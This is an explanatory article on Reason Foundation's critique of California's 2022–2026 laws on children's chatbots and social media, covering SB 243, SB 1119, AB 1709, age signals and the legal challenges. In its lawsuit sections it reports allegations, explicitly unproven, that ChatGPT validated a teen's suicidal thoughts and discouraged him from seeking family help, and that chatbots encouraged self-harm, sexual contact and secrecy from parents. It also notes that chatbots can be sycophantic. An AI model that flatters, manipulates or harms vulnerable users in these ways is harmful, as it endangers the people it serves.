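# Reason Foundation's critique of California's 2026 child online safety laws

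## How did California come to regulate children's chatbots and social media?

Between 2022 and 2026 California passed a series of laws on how technology companies may treat children, starting with privacy and social media. In October 2025 the state added rules for companion chatbots, AI systems that hold running conversations with people much as a friend would. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 more bills, which include time limits on minors' chatbot use and restrictions on certain social media features for users under 16. On 3 November 2026 Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, published a commentary by Nicole Shekhovtsova objecting that California had tightened its rules before anyone could tell whether the earlier, lighter ones worked.

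### Chatbots, feeds and age checks

A companion chatbot gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users in California, may add a name, a face, a voice and a memory of past chats. On Character.AI, one of the best-known services, users have built millions of characters. Some imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on one of the 2026 bills.

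Unlike a search engine, which returns results for a query, a companion chatbot presents a character that the user can come back to. It speaks in the first person, uses emotional language and can pick up where the last conversation ended. Some of these apps also send notifications that draw the user back into a chat.

Companion chatbots are harder to distinguish from homework tools. California's legal definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. It exempts customer service bots, internal business tools, video game characters and standalone voice-activated speakers, but has no general exemption for chatbots that students use for schoolwork. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can count as companion chatbots, because many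 of them recall earlier chats, express feelings and can be highly sycophantic, meaning they tend to flatter users and agree with them. The committee's reading does not bind courts, but it explains why a law about "companions" matters to the makers of the most widely used AI products. The committee also cites a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, which found that roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots and 11% did so daily.

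A personalised feed is a stream of posts that a social media platform chooses or ranks using data about the user. The platform records what a person watches, likes and lingers over to predict what will hold their attention next. The older alternative shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Personalised feeds often come with infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. California statutes call some personalised feeds "addictive feeds", a legal label that can apply whether or not a particular child shows any sign of addiction.

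To apply rules only to minors, a company has to know which users are minors. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from a parent's declaration to an ID check or a face scan. California's 2025 age assurance law, AB 1043, uses one of the less demanding methods. According to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*, providers of operating systems and app stores must ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. They then tell app developers which of four brackets the user falls into: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Users do not have to show a document, and unlike stricter laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana, AB 1043 does not require a parent's permission for downloads. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that a developer that receives the signal is legally considered to know the user's age range, even if it chooses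 to ignore the signal.

### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Two suicides did much to drive the chatbot bills. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager in Florida, had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot before he died in 2024. His mother sued the company in federal court, blaming the chatbot for his death. In October 2025, after this suit and several others, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle, which would end the case without a ruling on what caused his death.

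The second case gave SB 1119 its popular name, Adam's Law. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, died in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for help with his mathematics homework, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026). His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help.

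OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, relying on the same chat history as the plaintiffs. In a November 2025 court filing, the company called the death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also pointed to Raine's statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

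No ruling has yet tested the allegations in the Raine case or settled which reading is right. The steps so far have only organised the case for trial. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered it coordinated with about a dozen similar suits so that one court could handle their shared questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over. By early August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

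Press coverage of the 2026 laws has sometimes reported the Raine family's claims as fact, though the courts have not settled them. Wiener wrote that coaching by ChatGPT had isolated Raine from his family and friends. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that Raine died after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists the deaths of a 13-year-old in Colorado, whose family sued Character.AI, and of a 17-year-old in Georgia who had confided in ChatGPT. It quotes a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI companies that parents had reported chatbots encouraging self-harm, sexual contact and secrecy from parents. Lawsuits and parents' reports can establish that a danger deserves attention, but not how common it is or how many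 of these young people would have come to harm anyway.

The litigation has grown since the signing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Those complaints, too, contain allegations and no findings.

### The laws from 2022 to 2026

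The table lists the main measures in order. Bills labeled "AB" began in the State Assembly, and those labeled "SB" began in the State Senate.

| Date | Measure | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | AB 2273, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Online platforms must consider children's best interests and set protective defaults |
| 20 September 2024 | SB 976 | Limits on personalised feeds and notifications for minors |
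| 13 October 2025 | SB 243 | First state rules for companion chatbots |
| 13 October 2025 | AB 56 | Mental health warning labels on social media for users under 18 |
| 13 October 2025 | AB 1043 | Age brackets that app stores and operating systems pass to apps |
| 13 October 2025 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Would have kept minors from companion chatbots capable of certain harms |
| 10 September 2026 | 13 bills, including SB 1119 and AB 1709 | Chatbot time limits and safety duties; social media features for under-16s |

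Newsom called the first of these laws, the 2022 code, aggressive action to protect children when he announced it (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children’s Online Data and Privacy*, 2022). A year later NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, won a preliminary injunction against the code, an order that suspends a law while a court decides the case against it (Sperry, *What Does NetChoice v. Bonta Mean for KOSA*, 2023). The state's next attempt, SB 976, was narrower. It covered two features of social media, personalised feeds and notifications, and let parents consent to them.

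California legislators took up chatbots in 2025. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, relies mostly on disclosure and on a crisis protocol, an operator's written procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, reports that legislators weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature and that two prominent child safety groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, then withdrew their support. The groups instead backed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

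AB 1064 was much stricter. It would have prohibited operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage a child in sexually explicit conversation. Because a language model's output is hard to predict, the "foreseeably capable" test would have been hard to meet, and an operator might have met it only by shutting minors out. Governor Newsom gave this risk as his reason for vetoing the bill, writing that he supported its goal but that its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Critics thought other pressures contributed to the veto. Gizmodo relayed a report by the news site SFGate of a massive lobbying push by technology companies, and Mithani describes a negative social media campaign that technology lobbies had paid for. Newsom's objection could have been sincere despite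 the lobbying, and neither account shows which weighed more with him.

In the same veto message, issued the day he signed SB 243, Newsom promised to build on that law with another chatbot bill the next year. The timing bears on Shekhovtsova's complaint because it confirms that the results of SB 243 did not prompt the 2026 law. There were no results when Newsom made the promise. It also suggests that he saw SB 243 as a first step rather than an experiment whose outcome the state would wait for.

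Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots that would have bypassed the legislature. Other child safety advocates and civil society groups objected to its content and the process, and the two organizations dropped it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill then took up the measure's framework. The Senate passed its version 39 to 0. A coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive, but OpenAI came to support the final law.

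The social media bill signed at the same ceremony followed a settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by a coalition of states that it had knowingly damaged teenagers' mental health through addictive features. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, reports that the deal came as the trial began and requires Meta to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop notifications during school hours. Meta denied wrongdoing. Within weeks Newsom signed AB 1709, which requires social media platforms generally to either remove certain features for users under 16 or keep those users off altogether. The package also includes a bill that makes social media companies liable for harm to children and a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in companion chatbots.

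SB 1119 came just under eleven months after SB 243. In a written statement that day, Newsom gave the faster pace of innovation as the reason, saying "our protections must keep pace" (quoted in MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

### Why other states watch California

Many of the companies that these laws govern are headquartered in California, the most populous American state. A company that must rebuild its product for Californian teenagers may find it simpler to offer the same version everywhere. The legislators who wrote the 2026 bills want to set standards for states across the country, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026).

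Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on children's online safety, so states have written their own. Tech Policy Press cites a University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill count of 23 such laws in 13 states by 2023, with many more bills on the way. At the signing, Newsom said that California would lead the nation again but that the bar was "pretty damn low", and he called the failure of Congress and the president to act an abomination.

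California has followed other governments on child online safety as well as led them. It modelled its 2022 code on a British one, and SB 976 came after a New York law that let parents block algorithmic suggestions to their children (Fortune, 2024). Utah and Florida acted earlier to restrict minors' access to social media itself. California has a stronger claim to be first in regulating chatbots, so legislators elsewhere have few other examples to study.

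Other legislatures also learn from court challenges to California's laws, because they can copy wording that survives and avoid wording that fails. When the federal court suspended the 2022 code, Sperry immediately asked what the ruling meant for the Kids Online Safety Act, then before Congress, and for similar state bills.

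## What does Reason Foundation argue?

Reason Foundation objects to California's 2026 laws partly because other states tend to follow California. Shekhovtsova (2026) opens *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety* with this reason and a complaint about timing, then turns to SB 976, the 2024 law on personalised feeds.

### The foundation and the author

Reason Foundation has offices in Los Angeles and Washington, D.C. It publishes *Reason* magazine and studies subjects including public pensions, highways and criminal justice. *The Senate’s CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech*, its briefing on a federal bill, describes the foundation as a 501(c)(3) organisation, meaning a charity exempt from income tax under the US tax code. The foundation asks the public for donations, including cryptocurrency and planned gifts such as bequests. American law does not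 require such charities to publish their donors' names, so the foundation's public tax return need not show whether technology companies are among them. If a donor had a stake in these laws, readers would have reason to check the foundation's facts more closely, but that would not make its argument wrong.

Reason Foundation's *Roundup of California’s 2026 technology bills* (2026) states the three tests its technology team applies to each bill: whether it fosters innovation, competition and consumer choice. The tests do not include whether a bill would protect children, although the team also offers public officials free advice on several subjects, including child online safety.

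According to Reason Foundation, Shekhovtsova is a technology policy analyst who specialises in privacy, digital assets and AI regulation and holds a Master of Laws from George Washington University. She had previously criticised California's approach to AI in commentaries on SB 1047, an earlier bill that she thought might criminalise some work on open-source models.

Reason, the foundation's magazine, had already attacked the new social media law over privacy and free speech in *This California social media law is a privacy and free speech 'nightmare'* (2026), published the day after the signing. Shekhovtsova's opening is about evidence and timing, so a reader could accept it and still think the law is constitutional.

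### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. In recent years California passed fairly light rules on children's use of social media and companion chatbots.
2. There is not yet enough information to determine whether those rules work.
3. In 2026 the state nevertheless took a more prescriptive approach and heavily regulated how companies design their services.
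4. Other states often pass bills that mirror California's.
5. The trend towards heavier regulation and design mandates is therefore concerning.

A design mandate is a rule about how a company must or must not build a product. A rule that requires a notice or a parent's consent leaves the product largely unchanged.

Calling the earlier rules light is reasonably accurate for SB 976, since, as Shekhovtsova notes, that law left the choice to parents. But the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta’s Sponsored Bill to Protect Children from Social Media Addiction* (2024) harshly describes the features the law targets as coercing children into spending hours online.

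SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law, places light design requirements on companies, but its private right of action may be costly for them because it lets injured people sue, not only the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this provision drew attention because it could lead to large damage claims.

The progression from light to heavy also holds only from 2024 onwards. The suspended 2022 design code was broader than SB 976, so over the whole period California went from broad to narrow and back to broad.

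Reason Foundation argues that information is missing, but it sets two slightly different standards for how much is needed. In the commentary's subtitle, it asks for enough data to "prove" whether earlier legislation works, while in the text it asks only for enough to "determine" it. The second standard makes for a better argument, since legislatures seldom have proof that a law works before they amend it. The next section covers whether the data were missing in November 2026.

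Few people dispute that the 2026 rules are more prescriptive. TechNet, an industry group, complained that SB 1119, the 2026 chatbot bill, overlapped with SB 243, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The overlap lends some support to Shekhovtsova's point about timing. When a state adds a second chatbot law within a year of the first, it is harder to tell which law caused any later change.

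Legislators did, however, draw on lessons from earlier legislation and years of litigation, according to Dinzeo (2026) in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*. Legislators can learn from court cases which wording is likely to survive a challenge, but little about whether children sleep better or harm themselves less. Dinzeo and Shekhovtsova can therefore both be right, because they refer to different kinds of information.

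The premise about other states is plausible, but for the 2026 laws it is still a forecast. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-year, although it names only eleven. All of those laws came before the September package, so any legislators who copied California were copying SB 243, the lighter law. Some may instead have followed New York, which also had one of the first such laws.

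The states' rules differ in their details. Several states require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but for minors, some require the reminder every three hours and others every hour. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill.

In its briefings on federal bills, the foundation worries that state laws will differ too much. In one of them, *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, Shekhovtsova warns that chatbot developers could face competing duties from state to state and asks for a single federal standard. The foundation's worries about copying and variation are compatible if states borrow California's ideas and then change the details. But copying spreads good laws as readily as bad ones, so it makes California's choice matter more without showing that the choice was mistaken.

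### The unstated premise

The listed facts lead to the conclusion only if one also accepts that a legislature should normally wait for the results of light rules before imposing heavier ones. Most of the real disagreement is about this judgement.

There are decent reasons to wait before imposing heavier rules. Such rules may restrict speech, expose users' private data or take decisions away from parents, and a company that has rebuilt its product to comply may never restore what it removed. If a lighter rule would have protected children equally well, any such harm would have been unnecessary.

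But if chatbots or feeds do serious harm and the light rules are too weak, children will continue to be harmed during every year spent collecting data. Not knowing whether SB 243 works also means not knowing whether it is enough. Whether to act now or wait therefore depends on more than the lack of data. People will be more inclined to act now if they think the danger is grave and the new restrictions impose little burden.

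Shekhovtsova demands evidence for only some new laws. She names two parts of the 2026 session as positive examples for other states: protections for students, and protections for adults who want to remove childhood videos that their parents posted and made money from. These measures are also new, and nobody could have known their results by November 2026. So she objects specifically to untested restrictions on product design. This distinction is defensible, because a right to have a video removed burdens other people less than a rule about how a service must work for millions of users.

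The foundation's praise for the video measure also complicates its usual defence of parents. In its comments on other bills, it argues that parents should decide what their children do online, whereas this measure helps people undo a decision their parents made for them. The two positions are consistent if parental authority ends when the child grows up, but the measure still implies that parents can get such decisions wrong.

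The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also had a mixed response to the package. It opposed the social media law, AB 1709, but supported two of the other bills, according to *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans* (Liu and Alajaji, 2026).

### Three claims about evidence

Shekhovtsova's thesis is that there is too little information to judge whether California's earlier laws work. This is easy to confuse with two other claims made by critics of the 2026 laws. Some argue that the evidence shows the earlier laws have failed, and some that nobody has shown that chatbots or social media harm children.

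Shekhovtsova's opening argument does not depend on whether the products are harmful, since even people who agree that a product is dangerous can question whether last year's law reduced the danger. Some opponents of AB 1709 raised a broader objection by doubting the evidence of harm, which would count against light rules as well as heavy ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports in its analysis of the bill that industry groups, digital rights advocates and LGBTQ+ associations called that evidence unclear at best, while Common Sense Media and other supporters called it compelling.

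Evidence that the earlier laws had failed would weaken her case, because it would give legislators a good reason to try something stronger than notices and parental consent. Her argument is strongest while the results are unknown. It will lose force once there are good data, even if they show that the lighter rules worked and make the new ones look unnecessary.

A week before Shekhovtsova's commentary came out, a guest writer made a stronger claim in CalMatters' *AI and social media bans won't make California kids safer online* (2026), writing that the evidence so far mostly suggests that banning children from digital technologies does not protect them. This claim is about bans, not the lighter laws of 2024 and 2025. Supporting it would require studies of places that had tried bans, whereas Shekhovtsova needs only to show that California had not yet measured its own results.

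In her briefing on the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar minors from AI companions, Shekhovtsova made a stronger claim than she does at the start of the November commentary. She predicted that the bill would not materially improve child safety, basing this on privacy and legal arguments rather than on measurements of children's safety.

### Earlier positions on chatbots

Reason Foundation called for research before restrictions in 2025, when the legislature was considering AB 1064, a chatbot bill that Newsom later vetoed. In *California needs tech solutions, not just poorly defined AI regulations*, the foundation recognized that chatbots could be dangerous. It opened with the death of Sewell Setzer III and described harmful attachments to AI as a problem for which the bill had no clear solution.

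Reason Foundation criticised a broader version of AB 1064 than the one Newsom received. That version would have created an oversight board by 2028, required risk assessments and set fines of $25,000 per violation. It would also have banned chatbots that foster an "ongoing emotional attachment" in a child or manipulate the child in harmful ways. The foundation objected that the bill didn't define such terms and that no existing system could reliably tell whether a child was pretending, exploring a story or forming a real bond. It predicted that companies would try to avoid fines by stripping emotional language from their chatbots, which might then be unable to discuss even the Harry Potter books.

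The foundation supported this with the example of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turned users' statements back into questions. Users confided in it anyway. If people can become attached to something so basic, a ban on fostering attachment might apply to almost any conversational program. But a modern chatbot that remembers past conversations and expresses affection could create a much stronger bond than ELIZA did, so the example also supports more caution with children.

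As an alternative, the foundation proposed research pilots in which academics and technology companies would study AI's emotional effects on children and develop safeguards based on the findings. It modeled the pilots on a $100 million partnership between California and Google for journalism tools and media literacy, with $75 million from Google. The foundation was already asking for evidence before restrictions, as it did again in November 2026. But it set no timetable and did not explain what would protect children in the meantime, and its plan would give companies a part in studying their own products.

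AB 1064 was vetoed, so it will not produce any results. Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, blames the veto on lobbying and told the Daily Journal that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session.

Reason Foundation's view of rules like those in SB 243 is clearest in its comment on two Washington bills, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (26 February 2026). The foundation criticised the bills for regulating "excessive praise" and "suggestive dialogue" without defining either. It preferred their requirements that a chatbot disclose that it is not human and that its operator maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. SB 243 relies on the same two duties.

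It also proposed a safe harbour, a legal defence for operators that in good faith disclose that the service is AI, keep it from claiming to be human and refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. The foundation thought this would encourage companies to invest in safeguards while leaving reckless operators exposed to liability. However, the defence would protect companies for following procedures, even though those procedures could do little for a teenager in distress. Shekhovtsova says California should find out whether they help.

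Reason Foundation's later objection to design mandates fits awkwardly with its Washington comment, in which it asked for clear, testable requirements that focus on concrete product features. A limit on how long a minor can use a chatbot, which the 2026 California package includes, is easier to define and test than a rule about praise. Yet when the federal CHATBOT Act proposed time limits and other detailed parental controls, the foundation objected that the bill would freeze product design and replace standards based on outcomes. Regulators can check whether a company has installed a timer much more easily than they can check whether its product has made children safer. The foundation has asked for both feature requirements and outcome standards without fully explaining when it prefers one to the other.

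Reason Foundation raised a similar complaint about chatbots in toys. Its 25 March comment, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), points out that the bill would treat a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards. Since no improvement could make such a toy legal to sell, manufacturers would have no reason to compete on safety. The foundation also feared that the bill's definition of a toy, which covered products for anyone under 18, would include tutoring tools that use play.

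Reason Foundation wanted California to narrow the definition and extend the state's existing system for toys, which identifies particular hazards and sets standards for them. The ban was due to expire on 1 January 2031, and the foundation predicted that legislators would then be no closer to knowing how to regulate these toys. That prediction goes too far, because researchers could still study toys sold in other states and countries. But the point about incentives is sound while a ban lasts. The September package included a four-year moratorium on such toys.

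### Age signals and AB 1709

Caden Rosenbaum, who directs the foundation's technology policy work, wrote its 2026 comment on AB 1856, a bill to amend the state's age assurance law. The comment's title, as listed in Reason Foundation's *Censorship and Media*, indicates that it asks the state to make age disclosure voluntary to protect privacy. A voluntary system would collect less information, but apps would get no age signal from families that declined to take part. Alajaji (2026) reports in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* that legislators later narrowed the bill, and by July had removed language that would have expanded the existing law.

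AB 1709 changed more after the foundation commented on it. The version that Richard Sill, another of the foundation's analysts, commented on in April 2026 would have banned children under 16 from having social media accounts. In Reason Foundation's *California Assembly Bill 1709 would violate the First Amendment* (10 April 2026), he argued that this would shut a whole class of young people out of places where they find news, express themselves and take part in politics. He also objected that the bill would override parents and burden companies. He recommended existing safety tools, stronger parental controls and, where needed, age assurance that preserves privacy, but gave no data on how well any of these protect children.

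Some supporters of regulation shared his main objection. In a letter that June, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) said that a flat ban on accounts raised serious First Amendment problems, although it believed the Constitution left ample room for other rules. Legislators then rewrote the bill to prohibit certain design features for users under 16, and EPIC praised them on 1 September for preserving young people's access.

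Sill's objection, as he made it, therefore doesn't apply to the enacted law. The law does not ban accounts, and a platform can keep its younger users if it removes the prohibited features. Other critics say the practical result will be the same. Liu and Alajaji call the law a "functional ban", and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) says it will in effect bar young people from online tools. These critics will be right if the major platforms decide that a separate version for under-16s is not worth building. If the platforms do build one, teenagers will still be able to read and post, and calling the law a ban will look exaggerated.

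Sill's complaint about burdens on companies still applies after the rewrite, because a platform must identify which users are under 16 before it can change the product for them. ITIF repeated this objection on the day the law was signed and added that the law might conflict with existing California law. The state's age signals could make identifying these users easier, since their age brackets divide at 16.

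His objection about parents also still applies, but more narrowly. The April bill would have stopped parents from letting a 15-year-old open an account. The final law lets them do so if the platform still accepts users of that age. But EPIC and ITIF both describe the rule on features as a prohibition and mention no exception for parental consent. If their description is right, parents cannot choose to let their 15-year-old have a feed with infinite scroll, whereas SB 976 had left decisions about personalised feeds to parents.

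## What data had the earlier laws produced by November 2026?

Shekhovtsova was right that California's earlier laws had produced little official data by 3 November 2026, when the commentary came out. SB 243, the companion chatbot law, had been in force for ten months, but its first annual reports were not due until July 2027. A federal court had suspended the reporting duty in SB 976, the law on personalised feeds. AB 56, on warning labels, and AB 1043, on age signals from devices, had not yet taken effect.

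### What SB 243 requires of operators

As enacted, SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It sets no minimum number of users, so a small start-up has the same duties as a large company. A video game character is exempt only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice-activated speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship across conversations or gives answers likely to provoke an emotional response in the user.

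Whether SB 243 covers general-purpose assistants is less certain. A September 2025 analysis of the bill for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, whose makers explicitly market them as companions. In 2026 the Assembly committee that studied SB 1119 thought the definition could cover ChatGPT too. If the makers of general-purpose chatbots decide that SB 243 does not apply to them, the public reports will leave out the products that most people use.

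Some duties protect users of any age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly notify users that it is artificial. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. An operator that does not maintain a crisis protocol must not let its chatbot engage with anyone.

The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. At a minimum, it must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. The statute does not specify how much detail they must give or how reliably the system must recognise a user in danger. Two operators could therefore both comply even if one detects far more of these conversations than the other.

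Three further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor:

- It must tell the user that they are interacting with AI, even if nobody would mistake the chatbot for a person.
- During a continuing interaction it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

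The reminder must be on by default, which implies that someone can turn it off, though the statute does not specify who. It also does not define a "continuing" interaction, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for four hours without a break should see the reminder, but one who spreads those hours across short chats throughout the day might not.

The limits on sexual content are narrow too. They cover images and direct encouragement, so a written sexual role-play could fall outside them. Padilla introduced SB 300 in 2026 to strengthen protections against sexually explicit material. In a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, he called the 2025 law "a critical first step". A legislator can find this kind of gap by reading the statute, without waiting for a year of results.

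All three duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. SB 243 does not require operators to check ages, so in 2026 a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 might have received none of the extra protection. In *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen expected the age signals created by AB 1043 to become one of the main ways to determine when the child protections apply, but those signals were not due to begin until 2027.

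SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by an operator's violation can ask a court to order the operator to comply. They can also recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. The statute assigns no agency to inspect or fine operators. The Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department, receives the operators' annual reports and posts data from them, but SB 243 gives it no power to audit them.

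### When the chatbot reports are due

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on fiscal matters. The statute delays only the annual reports, not the notices, the crisis protocol or the right to sue. Some published summaries differ. EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup* gives the effective date as 1 July 2027, and *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code to include obligations*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy tracker, describes the law as being in a "grace period" from January 2026.

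From 1 July 2027, each operator must report the following to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year:

1. the number of times it referred a user to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year;
2. its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
3. its protocols for prohibiting a chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user.

Operators may not add anything else to the reports, including general statistics such as the number of users or the share who are minors. The reports must also exclude personal information, which protects users. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the resulting measurements are not on the list of items to report. The state will therefore learn how often a company sent referrals, but not how many people received them or whether anyone called for help.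 One user can receive many referrals, as OpenAI's account of the Raine case suggests.

Each report counts referrals from the preceding calendar year, so the 2027 reports should cover 2026, the law's first year. Operators that comply would already have been recording referrals when Shekhovtsova wrote, though they did not yet have to give the state a total. The statute sets no deadline for the Office of Suicide Prevention to post the data, so the public may have to wait beyond July 2027.

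The reports will not include a comparable count for 2025, before the law applied. If an operator reports 50,000 referrals for 2026, readers will not be able to tell from that number whether the law increased referrals, more people used the chatbot or the company improved its detection.

### Early signs of compliance with SB 243

The duty to publish crisis protocols began with the rest of the law in January 2026. Anyone could then check an operator's website for a protocol and compare it with the statute, long before the first annual report. A missing protocol would be evidence of a violation. If there was one, outsiders would still have to test the chatbot to find out whether it follows the protocol.

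The best-known lawsuits over chatbots provide little evidence about compliance with SB 243. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI before the law existed, under older legal rules. SB 243 doesn't displace such claims, because its duties and remedies add to those in other laws. A jury could therefore find a company liable in one of the coordinated cases without deciding anything about SB 243. The other states' suits against OpenAI don't show how well California's law works either.

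Companies also changed their products around the time Newsom signed SB 243, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025, about two weeks before the signing and about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced its ban on under-18s, which SB 243 does not require, in late October 2025, before the law took effect. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

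In January 2026, the month SB 243 took effect, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. The law did not require this either. The timing alone does not show that the law caused the change, since Meta was also facing lawsuits and criticism from parents. Legislation may still have influenced all three companies, because California was debating chatbot bills throughout 2025 and a company that expects stricter rules has reason to act early.

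Supporters and critics of SB 243 could not judge the law simply by whether teenagers came to less harm from chatbots in 2026. Harm might have fallen because one major service had by then barred minors altogether, or continued because operators ignored the law's duties or did not know which users were minors.

### SB 976 and the parental consent rule

SB 976 is older than SB 243, but its history in the courts makes it harder to assess. Legalfina's *Section § 27000* reproduces the law's current text from California's Health and Safety Code. The law's central rule prohibits platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without verifiable parental consent. Until the end of 2026, the rule applies only if the platform has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, a platform must either reasonably determine that a user is not a minor or obtain parental consent before providing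 such a feed.

Under the 2026 rule, a platform that does not know a user's age may show a personalised feed, but under the 2027 rule it must first find out the user's age. The law instructs California's attorney general to adopt regulations on age assurance and parental consent by the date the 2027 rule takes effect. Platforms may use the information they collect for these purposes only to comply with the law, and must generally delete it immediately afterwards.

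Minors can still use social media without a parent's consent. The definition of an addictive feed excludes direct messages, posts from accounts the user chose to follow, and results for search terms that the platform does not keep linked to the user. A 15-year-old without consent could therefore read friends' posts in chronological order, but the platform could not use the teenager's viewing history to pick the next video.

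Under SB 976, platforms also need a parent's consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May. Platforms must give parents controls that, by default, block access overnight, limit personalised feeds to one hour a day, hide "likes" and make the child's account private. Parents can also choose a default feed that does not draw on data about the child. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so families cannot sue under it.

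The law requires each platform to publish every year how many minors use it, how many of them have a parent's consent for a personalised feed, and how many have the parental controls switched on or off. Those figures would work quite well for measuring progress towards one of the law's stated aims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), legislators wanted to ensure that platforms obtained parental consent before exposing children to harmful and addictive features. The counts would show how often parents agreed, but not whether children slept better or felt less depressed.

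### What the courts suspended

NetChoice, the trade association that had challenged the 2022 design code, also sued over SB 976. On 31 December 2024 the federal district court in San Jose refused to suspend the rule on personalised feeds but blocked the limits on notifications, the overnight access setting and the duty to publish annual figures. The last of these matters most for Shekhovtsova's argument, since the public has no SB 976 figures partly because the industry's own association persuaded the court to block that duty.

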